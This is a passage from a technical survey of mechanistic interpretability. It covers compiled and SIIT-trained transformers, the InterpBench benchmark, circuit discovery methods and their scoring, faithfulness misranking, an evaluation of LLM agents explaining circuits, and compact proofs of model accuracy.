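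Some of this is easy to disguise by rotating the residual stream, which would spread each variable over many coordinates without changing the computation, as Lindner and colleagues point out. Other limitations come from RASP itself. A RASP selector either marks a position or doesn't, while a head in a language model can spread its attention unevenly. RASP programs also produce definite answers, while a head may only make some next words a little more likely.

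Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. On this view, compiled networks are good for testing a method but bad for developing one, because a developer might rely on their tidy structure. Lindner and colleagues also describe compiled networks as a minimum test, but they add that some methods might depend on features that only real models have. A failure on a compiled network therefore needs a closer look before it is attributed to the method.

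Tracr also leaves out normalization, which most language models apply to the residual stream before each layer. Normalization multiplies all of the stream's values by a common factor λ that changes from token to token. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) reports that this factor can vary more than 250-fold, which would ruin a compiled variable stored as a magnitude. Sah therefore stores a fixed reference value r beside each variable x. Normalization turns them into λr and λx, so their ratio is still x/r. The network approximates the division by adding up the responses of many units whose scales are spaced exponentially.

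Using this and related methods, Sah compiled circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication into two existing language models, with three and four billion parameters, without training. The models got 99.17% and 100% of 1,200 six-digit problems right. Sah also proved limits on the numerical error, which must stay below 0.5 for digits to carry correctly. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error is provably below 0.15 for intermediate values up to 81. In the 16-bit format used for the main test, the proven limit exceeds 0.5 for values above 28, so the evidence beyond that point is experimental. The compiled circuits sit in extra coordinates added to the models, which keeps them much more separate from the rest of the model than trained circuits would likely be.

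Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. They froze the compiled weights and trained one matrix, W, which compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions after each layer writes to it and expands it again before the next layer reads it. They trained W to preserve both the final output and the output of every layer.

For frac_prevs, 14 dimensions could be reduced to 6 without harming performance. With 8 dimensions, is_x and frac_prevs mostly kept separate directions, the directions for irrelevant tokens disappeared, and the positions ended up in overlapping directions. Researchers call this overlap *superposition* and believe it is common in large language models.

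The sorting program turned out differently. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for each token's target position. The compiler had given every possible position its own direction, but the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. A small amount of training had made the compiler's labels wrong, even though it explicitly rewarded keeping the layers the same.

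### Training a network to follow a program

If training can change a mechanism, it can also be used to impose one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) for this purpose. The researcher writes a program and decides which part of the network should hold each of its variables. Training then repeatedly performs interchange interventions on both, copying a value from a source input's run into a base input's run, and adjusts the network until its output after the swap matches the program's. The loss for a variable V is

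sum over pairs of inputs of Loss(program's output after swapping V, network's output after swapping the matching part)

Their smallest example is a network for "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. The program has one variable for x₁ and another for x₂. The network has two hidden units, which are supposed to play the same roles:

- h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
- h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

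The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. This is correct for all four inputs, since only (1, 1) gives a sum above 1, at 1.05.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first variable makes the program combine x₁ = 1 from the source with x₂ = 1 from the base and output "true". The network combines h₁ = 0.45 from the source with h₂ = 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95 and outputs "false". The network's output matches the program's on 26 of the 32 possible swaps (16 for each unit), so its *interchange intervention accuracy* is 81.25%, although its ordinary accuracy is 100%. One training step on a swap increases the two main weights by about 0.05 and makes the threshold slightly easier to reach. After that step, the outputs match on all 32 swaps.

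Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero over every pair of inputs, the network matches the program under every such swap. Larger problems have too many pairs to test, so researchers sample them and accept a small loss.

### Stopping leaks from the rest of the network

IIT only swaps the parts of the network that the researcher has matched to the program, so the remaining parts can still affect the output. *InterpBench* illustrates this problem using the program 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which is matched to the program. For instance, the matched node could hold 3x + 2 and the other two x and −x, with the output being the sum of all three. For x = 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. If we copy in the matched node's value from a run on x = 4, the output becomes 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the program predicts, so IIT would not correct the network. But if we copy in the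 second node's value from the same run, the output becomes 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so that node affects the result even though it is outside the supposed circuit.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), the method behind InterpBench, adds a penalty for this. Its loss has three terms:

- The IIT loss compares the network with the program after a swap inside the circuit.
- The strictness loss swaps a component outside the circuit and penalizes any departure from the correct answer for the base input.
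- The behaviour loss compares the network's ordinary output, without any swap, with the correct answer.

The strictness loss still lets outside components contribute a constant. If a head always adds 2 to the output, swapping its value between inputs changes nothing, and later layers can come to depend on the 2. The head's contribution may also vary on inputs unlike those in training.

For the first 16 models compiled from RASP programs, training swapped one outside component at a time. This can miss redundant pairs, where changing either component alone has no effect but changing both does. For 69 later models, training swapped each outside component with probability one half, so it often changed several at once. It also added the three terms into a single loss instead of updating the weights separately for each.

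### Building and checking InterpBench

InterpBench has 86 models. 85 of them follow circuits that Tracr compiled from programs, 59 taken from TracrBench and 26 written by GPT-4. The remaining model follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for indirect object identification in GPT-2. This task means completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mueller and colleagues later trained their own model to follow this circuit for MIB. The training took 70 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

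The trained models have up to four heads per layer, while their Tracr originals usually have one or two. This leaves some heads outside the circuit for a discovery tool to reject. The training program assigned each compiled head to a random head in the same layer. For the 16 main models, training used between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs and continued until the network passed every swap test, both inside and outside the circuit, on a separate validation set.

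InterpBench checked the result by swapping the value of one component at a time and counting how often the output changed. In most of the 16 models, swapping any circuit component changed the output in every test, while swapping a component outside the circuit had almost no effect. Models trained with plain IIT failed this check because components outside the circuit consistently had large effects. For the SIIT models, replacing a component's value with its average gave similar results to swapping it.

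Two harsher tests gave worse results. One set each component to zero, and the other replaced all the components outside the circuit with their averages at once. That replacement should leave the behaviour intact if the circuit alone produces it. The table gives results for five of the models. For numerical outputs, InterpBench counted a difference of 0.05 or more as a change.

| Task | Largest effect of swapping one outside component | Largest effect of zeroing one outside component | Accuracy with all outside components averaged |
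|---|---|---|---|
| Running fraction of "x" (frac_prevs) | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing brackets | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Copying the input | 1% | 0% | 63% |
| Detecting spam words | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Classifying emojis by sentiment | 0% | 0% | 100% |

InterpBench notes that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, and that replacing many activations at once can put a network into a state it never normally enters. If the outside components contribute a constant, as SIIT allows, removing it would disrupt the layers that rely on it, which would explain some of the zeroing results. A constant can't explain the averaging results, because averaging leaves it unchanged. The outside components' outputs must therefore vary at least slightly between inputs, and their small effects may add up.

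The 0% for frac_prevs is partly due to the strict tolerance. Accuracy rises to 84.1% if errors of up to 0.25 count as correct, and to 98.9% if errors of up to 0.5 do. But the correct answers all lie between 0 and 1, so a network that always output 0.5 would score 100% at the looser tolerance. On this test, the frac_prevs circuit alone does not reproduce the running fraction with any useful precision.

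The answer key can also include a component that does nothing. In the model that copies its input, swapping one of the two components listed as the circuit had no measurable effect. A discovery tool would be marked down for leaving that component out, even though the omission looks correct.

### How realistic the trained models are

For frac_prevs, InterpBench compares the weights in one MLP matrix across networks made in different ways. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far each network's distribution of weights is from that of an ordinarily trained network. The Tracr network scored 6.87 and the SIIT network 0.16, so the SIIT network's weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinary network. But the score doesn't depend on how the weights are arranged, so shuffling the matrix at random would destroy the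 computation and leave the score unchanged.

In a second comparison, the team used ACDC, a circuit discovery tool, to choose components to remove at various settings, and recorded how accurate each network remained. Across five tasks, the accuracy of the SIIT networks had a correlation of 0.80 with that of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr. Plain IIT did slightly better than SIIT on both measures, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. The team consider the differences between IIT and SIIT too small to support a firm conclusion.

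SIIT networks show at least one sign of being unusual. Their gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes inside the network, are very small, possibly because training continued until every swap test passed. Several discovery tools rely on gradients, so they could score worse on a benchmark built from SIIT networks for a reason that has little to do with ordinary networks.

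The circuits are also tiny. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* describes labelling the components of 84 InterpBench circuits by tracing each one back to the RASP variable it implements. This produced 163 labelled components, or about two per circuit. SIIT fixes the role of a whole head but not its internal workings, so the answer key doesn't show whether the head does its job by choosing which positions to attend to or by what it copies from them.

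The method does not work for every program, either. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 further programs from TracrBench. In 21 cases, the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, leaving eight usable models. A benchmark built this way mostly contains mechanisms that are easy to train into a network, and these may also be easier than average to find.

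Some independent evidence suggests that SIIT produces real differences in mechanism. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting its elements. They used the InterpBench method to train 100 networks for each program and compared the networks' internal activations. Networks trained on the same program were hard to tell apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the different sorting programs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. But Sun and Toneva describe the networks as at least 96% accurate, so some give wrong answers where their program would give the right one. They also caution that agreement with a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient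 for an explanation to be right.

### How the checks compare with a proof

Passing every test in a random sample gives a statistical guarantee. If a network passes 4,000 independent random tests, the size of InterpBench's smallest validation sets, we can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 0.08% of further tests drawn in the same way. The actual guarantee is somewhat weaker, because training stopped only once the network had passed those tests, so it was partly selected for passing them. Some of the later models fall slightly short of passing every test. In the one that counts how often each token occurs, swaps outside the circuit leave the output unchanged 99.6% of the time.

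A failure rate of 0.08% would refute a verified property, and the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench showed that a network can fail on inputs that even an extensive search misses. The claim that a head is outside the circuit of an SIIT model is therefore a well-supported approximation rather than a proven fact. For frac_prevs, the approximation is not especially close.

For the smallest models, researchers could test every case instead of a sample. A version of frac_prevs with four tokens and exactly four positions has 256 inputs, and so 65,536 ordered pairs of base and source. If six components lie outside the circuit, there are 64 ways to choose which of them to swap. Testing every choice on every pair requires about 4.2 million runs, which take little compute for a network this small. If the model passed, no such swap could change the output by more than the chosen tolerance, at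 least when all the swapped values come from the same source input.

Until someone does this, a disagreement between a tool and the answer key means different things in the two kinds of network. If a tool reports that an idle head in a Tracr network matters, the tool is wrong, because the head's weights are zero. If it reports the same about an outside head in an SIIT model, it may have found a leak. Swapping that head's value on a few thousand inputs would help settle whether it has, and a benchmark could do this automatically before counting the answer as a mistake.

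## How well do interpretability tools recover known circuits?

If researchers know a network's true circuit, they can test a circuit discovery tool by counting the connections it wrongly includes or leaves out. They usually score these connections, called *edges*, instead of whole components. An edge runs from one component to a later one that uses its output, so two circuits can contain the same attention heads and still have different edges.

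### Scoring a discovered circuit

Two rates measure how well a discovered circuit matches the real one. The *true-positive rate* is the share of the real circuit's edges that the tool found. The *false-positive rate* is the share of edges outside the real circuit that the tool included.

Most tools have a setting that controls the circuit's size, so each can produce a series of circuits. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic curve) plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across that series. The area under it, the *AUROC*, is 1 for a perfect tool and about 0.5 for random guessing.

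Suppose a network has eight edges, and edges A, C and F form the circuit. A tool ranks the edges from most to least important as A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H.

| Edges kept | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0/5 |
| A to C | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| A to F | 3/3 | 3/5 |
| A to H | 3/3 | 5/5 |

The area under this curve, drawn in steps, is (1/5 × 1/3) + (2/5 × 2/3) + (2/5 × 1) = 11/15, or about 0.73. Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 15 ways to pair a circuit edge with an edge outside the circuit, and the tool ranks the circuit edge higher in 11 of them.

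AUROC can make a tool look better than it is when the circuit is small. If 10 of 1,000 edges belong to the circuit and a tool ranks 20 wrong edges above all 10, its AUROC is still 0.98, even though two-thirds of its top 30 edges are wrong.

### Four search methods

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the value on one edge at a time with its value from a contrasting input. If this changes the network's output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. It has to run the network again for every edge, so it is slow on large models.

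Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every replacement at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, calculate it for each edge as

estimated effect = (replacement value − original value) × slope

where the slope measures how fast the output score changes as the edge's value changes. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to find slopes) are enough for all the edges. EAP then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

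EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the original and the contrasting input. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Hanna and colleagues added this step to make the discovered circuits more faithful.

Subnetwork probing learns a number between 0 and 1 for each component, which sets how much of the component's original value to keep. Training adjusts these numbers to preserve the network's output, while a penalty pushes them towards 0. After training, the method rounds each number to 0 or 1. An edgewise version does the same for edges.

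Network P, which outputs b + ReLU(a − b), shows why averaging the slope can help. On the input (3, 5), the ReLU receives −2 and is off. If we replace that −2 with 8, the value the ReLU receives on the input (9, 1), the output rises from 5 to 13, so the true effect is 8. EAP multiplies the change in the ReLU's input, 10, by the slope at −2, which is 0. It therefore estimates an effect of 0 and would discard the connection. At ten evenly spaced points between the two inputs, the slope is 0 twice and 1 eight times. The average is 0.8, so EAP-IG estimates 10 × 0.8 = 8, the exact effect. In a larger network, the estimate would only be approximate.

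EAP's estimates can also be too large. Syed and colleagues compared them with the measured effects of patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The two were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and EAP typically overestimated an edge's effect by a factor of about two.

### Early tests on human-found and compiled circuits

The first tests mostly used circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. In one task, GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, ACDC selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which were in the circuit researchers had found. Syed and colleagues then found that EAP had a higher AUROC than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though its estimates of each edge's effect were poor.

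Both teams warned that these reference circuits were unreliable. The manually identified circuit for indirect object identification has 1,041 edges, and Conmy and colleagues thought that such circuits probably included unnecessary edges and missed important ones. A tool could therefore score lower for correctly leaving out an unnecessary edge or including an important one that the reference circuit missed.

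Compiled networks avoid this problem, and Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two made with Tracr. One calculated the running fraction of "x" tokens and the other reversed a list. ACDC did poorly on both when they replaced edge values with values from other inputs, but it recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold above zero when they used zeros instead.

A likely reason is that some edges in a compiled network carry the same value on both inputs, such as a token's position. Swapping in the identical value changes nothing, so ACDC discards the edge, but replacing it with zero disrupts the computation, so ACDC keeps it. Zero also works well as a replacement in Tracr networks because their idle components already output zero. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how ACDC would do on a trained network, where zeroing can have misleading effects.

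### Scores on InterpBench

*InterpBench* evaluates five methods on its 16 main models, which were trained to follow compiled circuits. It plots the AUROC scores without listing them, but gives statistical comparisons. The middle column below is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
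|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The team concluded that ACDC was significantly better than every other method except EAP-IG. But its advantage over edgewise subnetwork probing is tiny, and the three best methods performed similarly in practice. The p-values look like they come from a test that compares methods model by model, in which a small advantage can be significant if it is consistent.

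ACDC usually scored at least as well on the original Tracr networks as on the trained ones, with five exceptions when the team scored edges. This suggests that circuits are somewhat harder to find when gradient descent has produced the weights. The scoring was also fairly lenient, since the team counted an attention head as found if a tool selected any part of it. They chose this rule because InterpBench fixes the role of a whole head, while the tools test its parts separately.

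EAP had beaten ACDC on circuits identified by humans, but it came last on InterpBench. InterpBench suggests that the networks' very small gradients may be the cause, since they affect EAP directly. Later results from Geng and colleagues fit this explanation. On an InterpBench model that divides a list by its largest element, circuits found by EAP reproduced an average of 26% of the model's answers, compared with 100% for EAP-IG. On four tasks in ordinarily trained language models, EAP was never more than eight percentage points behind. The way the InterpBench networks were trained therefore probably contributed to EAP's last place.

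These scores are from 2023 and 2024, and the methods have since improved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two approaches did particularly well at finding circuits in a competition based on the MIB benchmark. One combined several methods, and the other filtered out components whose contribution to the model's behaviour was unstable.

Most of MIB's models are pretrained language models with no known circuit. For these, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They report the area under the resulting curve and the curve's distance from perfect faithfulness. They use AUROC only for the model they trained to follow a known circuit. Progress on the other models therefore depends on faithfulness being a good guide to which circuit is better.

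### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Geng and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. Equal size matters because a larger circuit would tend to reproduce more of the model's behaviour just because it contains more of the model. They used ten InterpBench models, as well as pretrained language models on four tasks for which people had found circuits.

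Each circuit received two scores. The first, F, is a standard faithfulness score that uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on 100 prompts. F was calculated with three kinds of replacement for the values outside the circuit: values from another prompt (*resampling*), averages and zeros.

The second score, Q, is the percentage of the circuit's top answers on 100 new prompts that match the full model's, including the model's mistakes. For the task about years, Q is instead the percentage of answers that are a later year. Q always uses resampling. A pair is *misranked* if the circuit with the lower Q scores better on F.

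The first set of circuits was made without a discovery tool, by removing some edges from the known or human-found circuit and adding the same number from outside it. The changes ranged from a single edge to 75% of the circuit. For one task, whole attention heads were changed instead of edges. With resampling, F misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs of altered circuits, depending on the task. With zeros, the rate reached about 70% on two InterpBench models, which is worse than random guessing, since that would misrank no more than half.

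Some of these mistakes were large. For an InterpBench model that swaps neighbouring elements of a list, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with altered versions using zeros. F ranked the worse circuit higher in 129 of 180 pairs. On average, these worse circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the better ones.

They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edgewise subnetwork probing 30 times on each task, giving 1,680 circuits, and compared pairs of different circuits found by the same method. The table gives the percentage of pairs that F misranked.

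| Method | Pretrained models: resampling | Mean | Zero | InterpBench: resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 29.5 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 8.4 | 25.6 | 51.9 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 38.9 |

The 13.2% to 24.4% range for resampling on pretrained models mostly reflects misranked pairs with small losses in Q. The median loss among those pairs was 0.67 percentage points, or two answers out of 300 (100 prompts with three replacement prompts each). Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs involved a loss of five points or more. F and Q also use different prompts, so chance alone would reverse some pairs of nearly equal circuits.

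It isn't always clear that F is the score at fault, either. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another 90% and 10%. The first circuit has the wrong top answer but almost the right probabilities, so it scores better on F, while the second scores better on Q. I would call the first a better copy of the model on this prompt, although under Geng and colleagues' definition, F's ranking would be a mistake if it held across the test.

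The results for mean and zero replacement are harder to dismiss, because both the error rates and the losses are often larger. But Q is calculated with resampling, so a circuit that performs poorly with values from other prompts gets a low Q even if it would work well among the model's normal activations. The best-supported conclusion from the experiment is that the choice of replacement can reverse which circuit looks better.

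Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to *context distortion*, in which replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least 0.5 points and the mistake appeared on both sets of prompts. They restored the full model's values on some of the connections outside the circuits and left the circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections for each pair. If a selection worked, they checked it on the second set of prompts.

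Restoring groups of connections reversed the wrong preference in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups was enough, which suggests that a few signals from outside the circuit can determine which circuit scores higher. The second set of prompts makes a chance result less likely. However, a restored value can carry information that the circuit would never have calculated itself. The experiment supports context distortion as a cause of these errors but doesn't provide a better way to score circuits.

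### Matching behaviour or matching the answer key

Since Q measures behaviour, a high Q does not mean that a tool found the known circuit. On all ten InterpBench models, the circuits from EAP-IG had an average Q at least as high as the known circuit's, which makes the known circuit an awkward standard for judging behaviour. On the model that reverses a list, for example, the EAP-IG circuits matched 100% of the full model's answers, while the known circuit matched 97.8%.

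There are at least two possible explanations. The training method behind InterpBench lets components outside the circuit have small effects, so a tool can improve Q by including edges that carry those effects. Alternatively, a circuit can give the right answers by some other route while the rest of the network is replaced. Q alone can't distinguish between them, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their results show a failure to rank behaviour correctly, not a failure to identify the mechanism.

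A known circuit's edges depend on how researchers define them. Geng and colleagues found that copying InterpBench's listed edges into their software could leave out part of what the circuit's components contribute. To reproduce the original computation, they kept every outgoing edge from each component in the circuit, which increased one circuit from 30 edges to 587. If a tool reported one of the other 557 edges, a scorer using the 30-edge list would count it as a false positive, even though it comes from a component in the circuit.

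A test on known circuits needs to report both overlap and behaviour. A tool with high overlap and low Q has probably missed something essential. If overlap is low but Q is high, the tool may have found a leak, an alternative route or a fault in the answer key. Rerunning the misranking test on InterpBench with overlap in place of Q would also be useful, because it would show whether relying on faithfulness leads researchers towards the wrong mechanism. That question is more important for anyone using faithfulness to explain a network.

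### Sparse autoencoders and known variables

Circuit discovery selects whole heads and MLPs, but one component can carry several pieces of information. Researchers try to separate these with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. They hope each direction, or *feature*, corresponds to one meaningful property.

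A network with known internal variables would be a natural test for sparse autoencoders, since a good one should recover those variables. InterpBench does not run this test because each of its models performs a single task and has too few features for the result to mean much. It suggests training one model to implement many circuits at once, which would give a sparse autoencoder more features to separate.

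Mueller and colleagues ran a related test on pretrained language models. They proposed a variable for a task, used each method to find features that might hold it, and checked with interchange interventions whether changing those features had the predicted effect. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which, unlike a sparse autoencoder, learns directions using the proposed variable as a guide. These results count against using sparse autoencoder features as a ready-made list of the variables in a model's computation, though the features may still be meaningful.

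### Explaining a circuit after finding it

Even a perfect list of edges doesn't show what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark in which an AI agent receives the correct circuit and must explain it. Its 84 InterpBench circuits contain 163 labelled components, of which 120 are MLPs and 43 are attention heads.

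For each component, the agent must choose one of five role tags and write a short description. It must also work out what task the whole circuit performs. The agent gets examples of inputs and outputs but no description of the task.

HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) is an agent that examines a component's activations, proposes a role for the component and writes code to test the proposal by patching. If the test refutes the proposal, it tries again, up to three times. On the network that calculates the running fraction of "x", for example, one agent proposed that the first MLP detects "x". It planned to swap the MLP's activations between "x" and other tokens, and predicted that the output would change as if the tokens themselves had been swapped.

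The researchers ran HyVE with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored every model's component and task descriptions, and the researchers used the lower of the two scores. All values run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
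| Correct task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without an error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they seem. The benchmark has 72 "mappers", 33 "combiners" and 15 "indicators", which add up to the number of MLPs. The 32 "aggregators" and 11 "routers" add up to the number of attention heads. If the first three tags apply only to MLPs and the other two only to heads, an agent that called every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right 64% of the time without running any experiments. Qwen's 67% is barely better. Describing the components is a harder test, and even the best score on it was 0.59.

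HyVE's first guesses usually fitted its observations, at least with the three stronger models. Most of its problems came when it tested those guesses. Human raters scored the test plans for 17 components from 0 (tests nothing relevant) to 2 (tests the whole claim). GPT-5.4 had the best average, 1.71, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code almost always ran, but its plans averaged only 1.24. In one case, an agent claimed that an MLP transformed each token separately, when the MLP helped calculate the sequence's length. The agent proposed a test that removed a few highly active neurons, which could not have confirmed or refuted the claim.

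Many of the code failures were ordinary programming errors, such as arrays with the wrong shape. Stronger models have since replaced all four, so current agents would probably write working code more often. Designing an experiment that could prove the explanation wrong may remain difficult for longer.

Skipping the validation tests lowered some scores surprisingly little. GPT-5.4's task accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.75 to 0.65. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also attempted 31 of the tasks without HyVE's fixed procedure and identified them as often as HyVE did. It patched the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

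Task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands a mechanism. An agent can recognize from a network's inputs and outputs that it reverses lists, and its account of the components may then be only a plausible guess about how such a network could work. A benchmark could test for this by including pairs of networks that behave identically but work differently, like P and Q, so that input-output examples would not help tell them apart.

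The researchers also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained language model. The circuit had ten components, including some that appeared important but had little causal effect. Claude described eight correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got only one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a signal that correlated with the answer as a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, and the answer key came from the researchers' own patching experiments because the circuit wasn't built to a known design.

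## Can a proof built from an explanation measure how good the explanation is?

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to grade explanations of ordinarily trained networks, for which there is no known correct explanation to compare against. The method turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Someone who understands how a network works shouldn't need to run it on every input to establish its accuracy, so a better explanation should give a higher guaranteed minimum, a shorter calculation or both.

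### The theorem and its two scores

Let s be a network's true average score over all the inputs in a domain. The score can be any measure of performance, but these experiments use accuracy and weight all inputs equally. The theorem then has the form

s ≥ b

where b is a number called the *bound*. The proof has two parts. One is a program, C, that takes the network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, Q, that C never returns a number above the true accuracy, whatever weights it receives. Running C on a particular network gives b, and the record of that run, together with Q, proves the theorem for that network.

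Q must hold even for networks that the explanation describes wrongly, so a false explanation can lower the bound but can't make it false. Gross and colleagues wrote Q on paper, not in a proof checker. Q concerns real numbers, and they leave the effects of rounding to later work.

An explanation gets two scores. *Tightness* is b divided by the true accuracy, and *compactness* is how few arithmetic operations C needs. Compactness counts only the computation needed to check the proof, so time spent studying the network does not affect it.

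Some proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy require no understanding of the network. A program can return 0 without looking at the network, or it can run the network on every input and return the exact accuracy. Jason Gross described a range of options between these two in an interview with Filan (2025), *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. If a network is always right, running it on a tenth of the inputs proves that its accuracy is at least 10%. An explanation is useful only if it proves a higher bound with the same amount of computation.

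Every explanation leaves out parts of the network, and a proof has to assume the worst about them rather than patch them with ordinary values. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. Suppose the explained parts of a network give the right answer a lead of 5 over the next-best answer, and the unexplained parts can change that lead by at most 3. The lead is then at least 2, so the network's answer is certainly right. If the unexplained parts could change the lead by 6, the program would have to count the input as a failure, even if the network gets it right.

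An average can hide rare but serious failures. But the program bounds groups of inputs separately before combining the bounds, so a researcher can give more weight to the important groups without devising a new proof.

### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head, no MLP and no normalization. Each was trained on fewer than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible input sequences. On average, the networks get 99.92% of all sequences right.

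The output comes from the last position, and the calculation there splits into three parts. One determines how much attention each number gets. Another determines how each number affects the answer scores when the head attends to it. The third is a direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head. Gross and colleagues examined these parts in one network and then checked their findings on all 151:

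- Attention grows with size. When a number increases by 1, its attention score rises by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The last number in the sequence, from which the head attends, has almost no effect on this pattern.
- The head copies what it attends to. Each number raises its own answer score by about 22 more than it raises the average alternative. This breaks down for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences contain nothing larger.
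- Position hardly matters. Removing its effect on attention changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.
- The direct path has little effect on the answer.

For example, if the sequence contains 50, 49, 10 and 3, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49. The hardest case for 50 is a sequence with three 49s, where 50 gets about 53%.

### How each finding shortens the proof

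Running every sequence takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. The first shortcut works because an attention head calculates a weighted average. Take the sequence (10, 20, 50, 30). If position has no effect, the head's output on it lies between its outputs on (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30). The direct path's output is the same for all three sequences because they end in the same number. So if the model gives 50 the highest score on both of the simpler sequences, it also does so on the original.

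The program therefore has to test only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose these three numbers. Position has a small effect, so the program assumes the least favourable order instead of trying every order. This is called the *cubic* proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. The bound is below the true accuracy because the program counts a sequence as wrong if any of its worst-case substitutes fails.

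A *sub-cubic* proof can't check every combination of three numbers. It relies on the finding that numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so the program can treat them as a single case and assume the most harmful one is present. The direct path is weak, so the program can also assume the worst last number for that path separately. This reduces the work to about 2²¹ operations but lowers the guarantee to about 70%.

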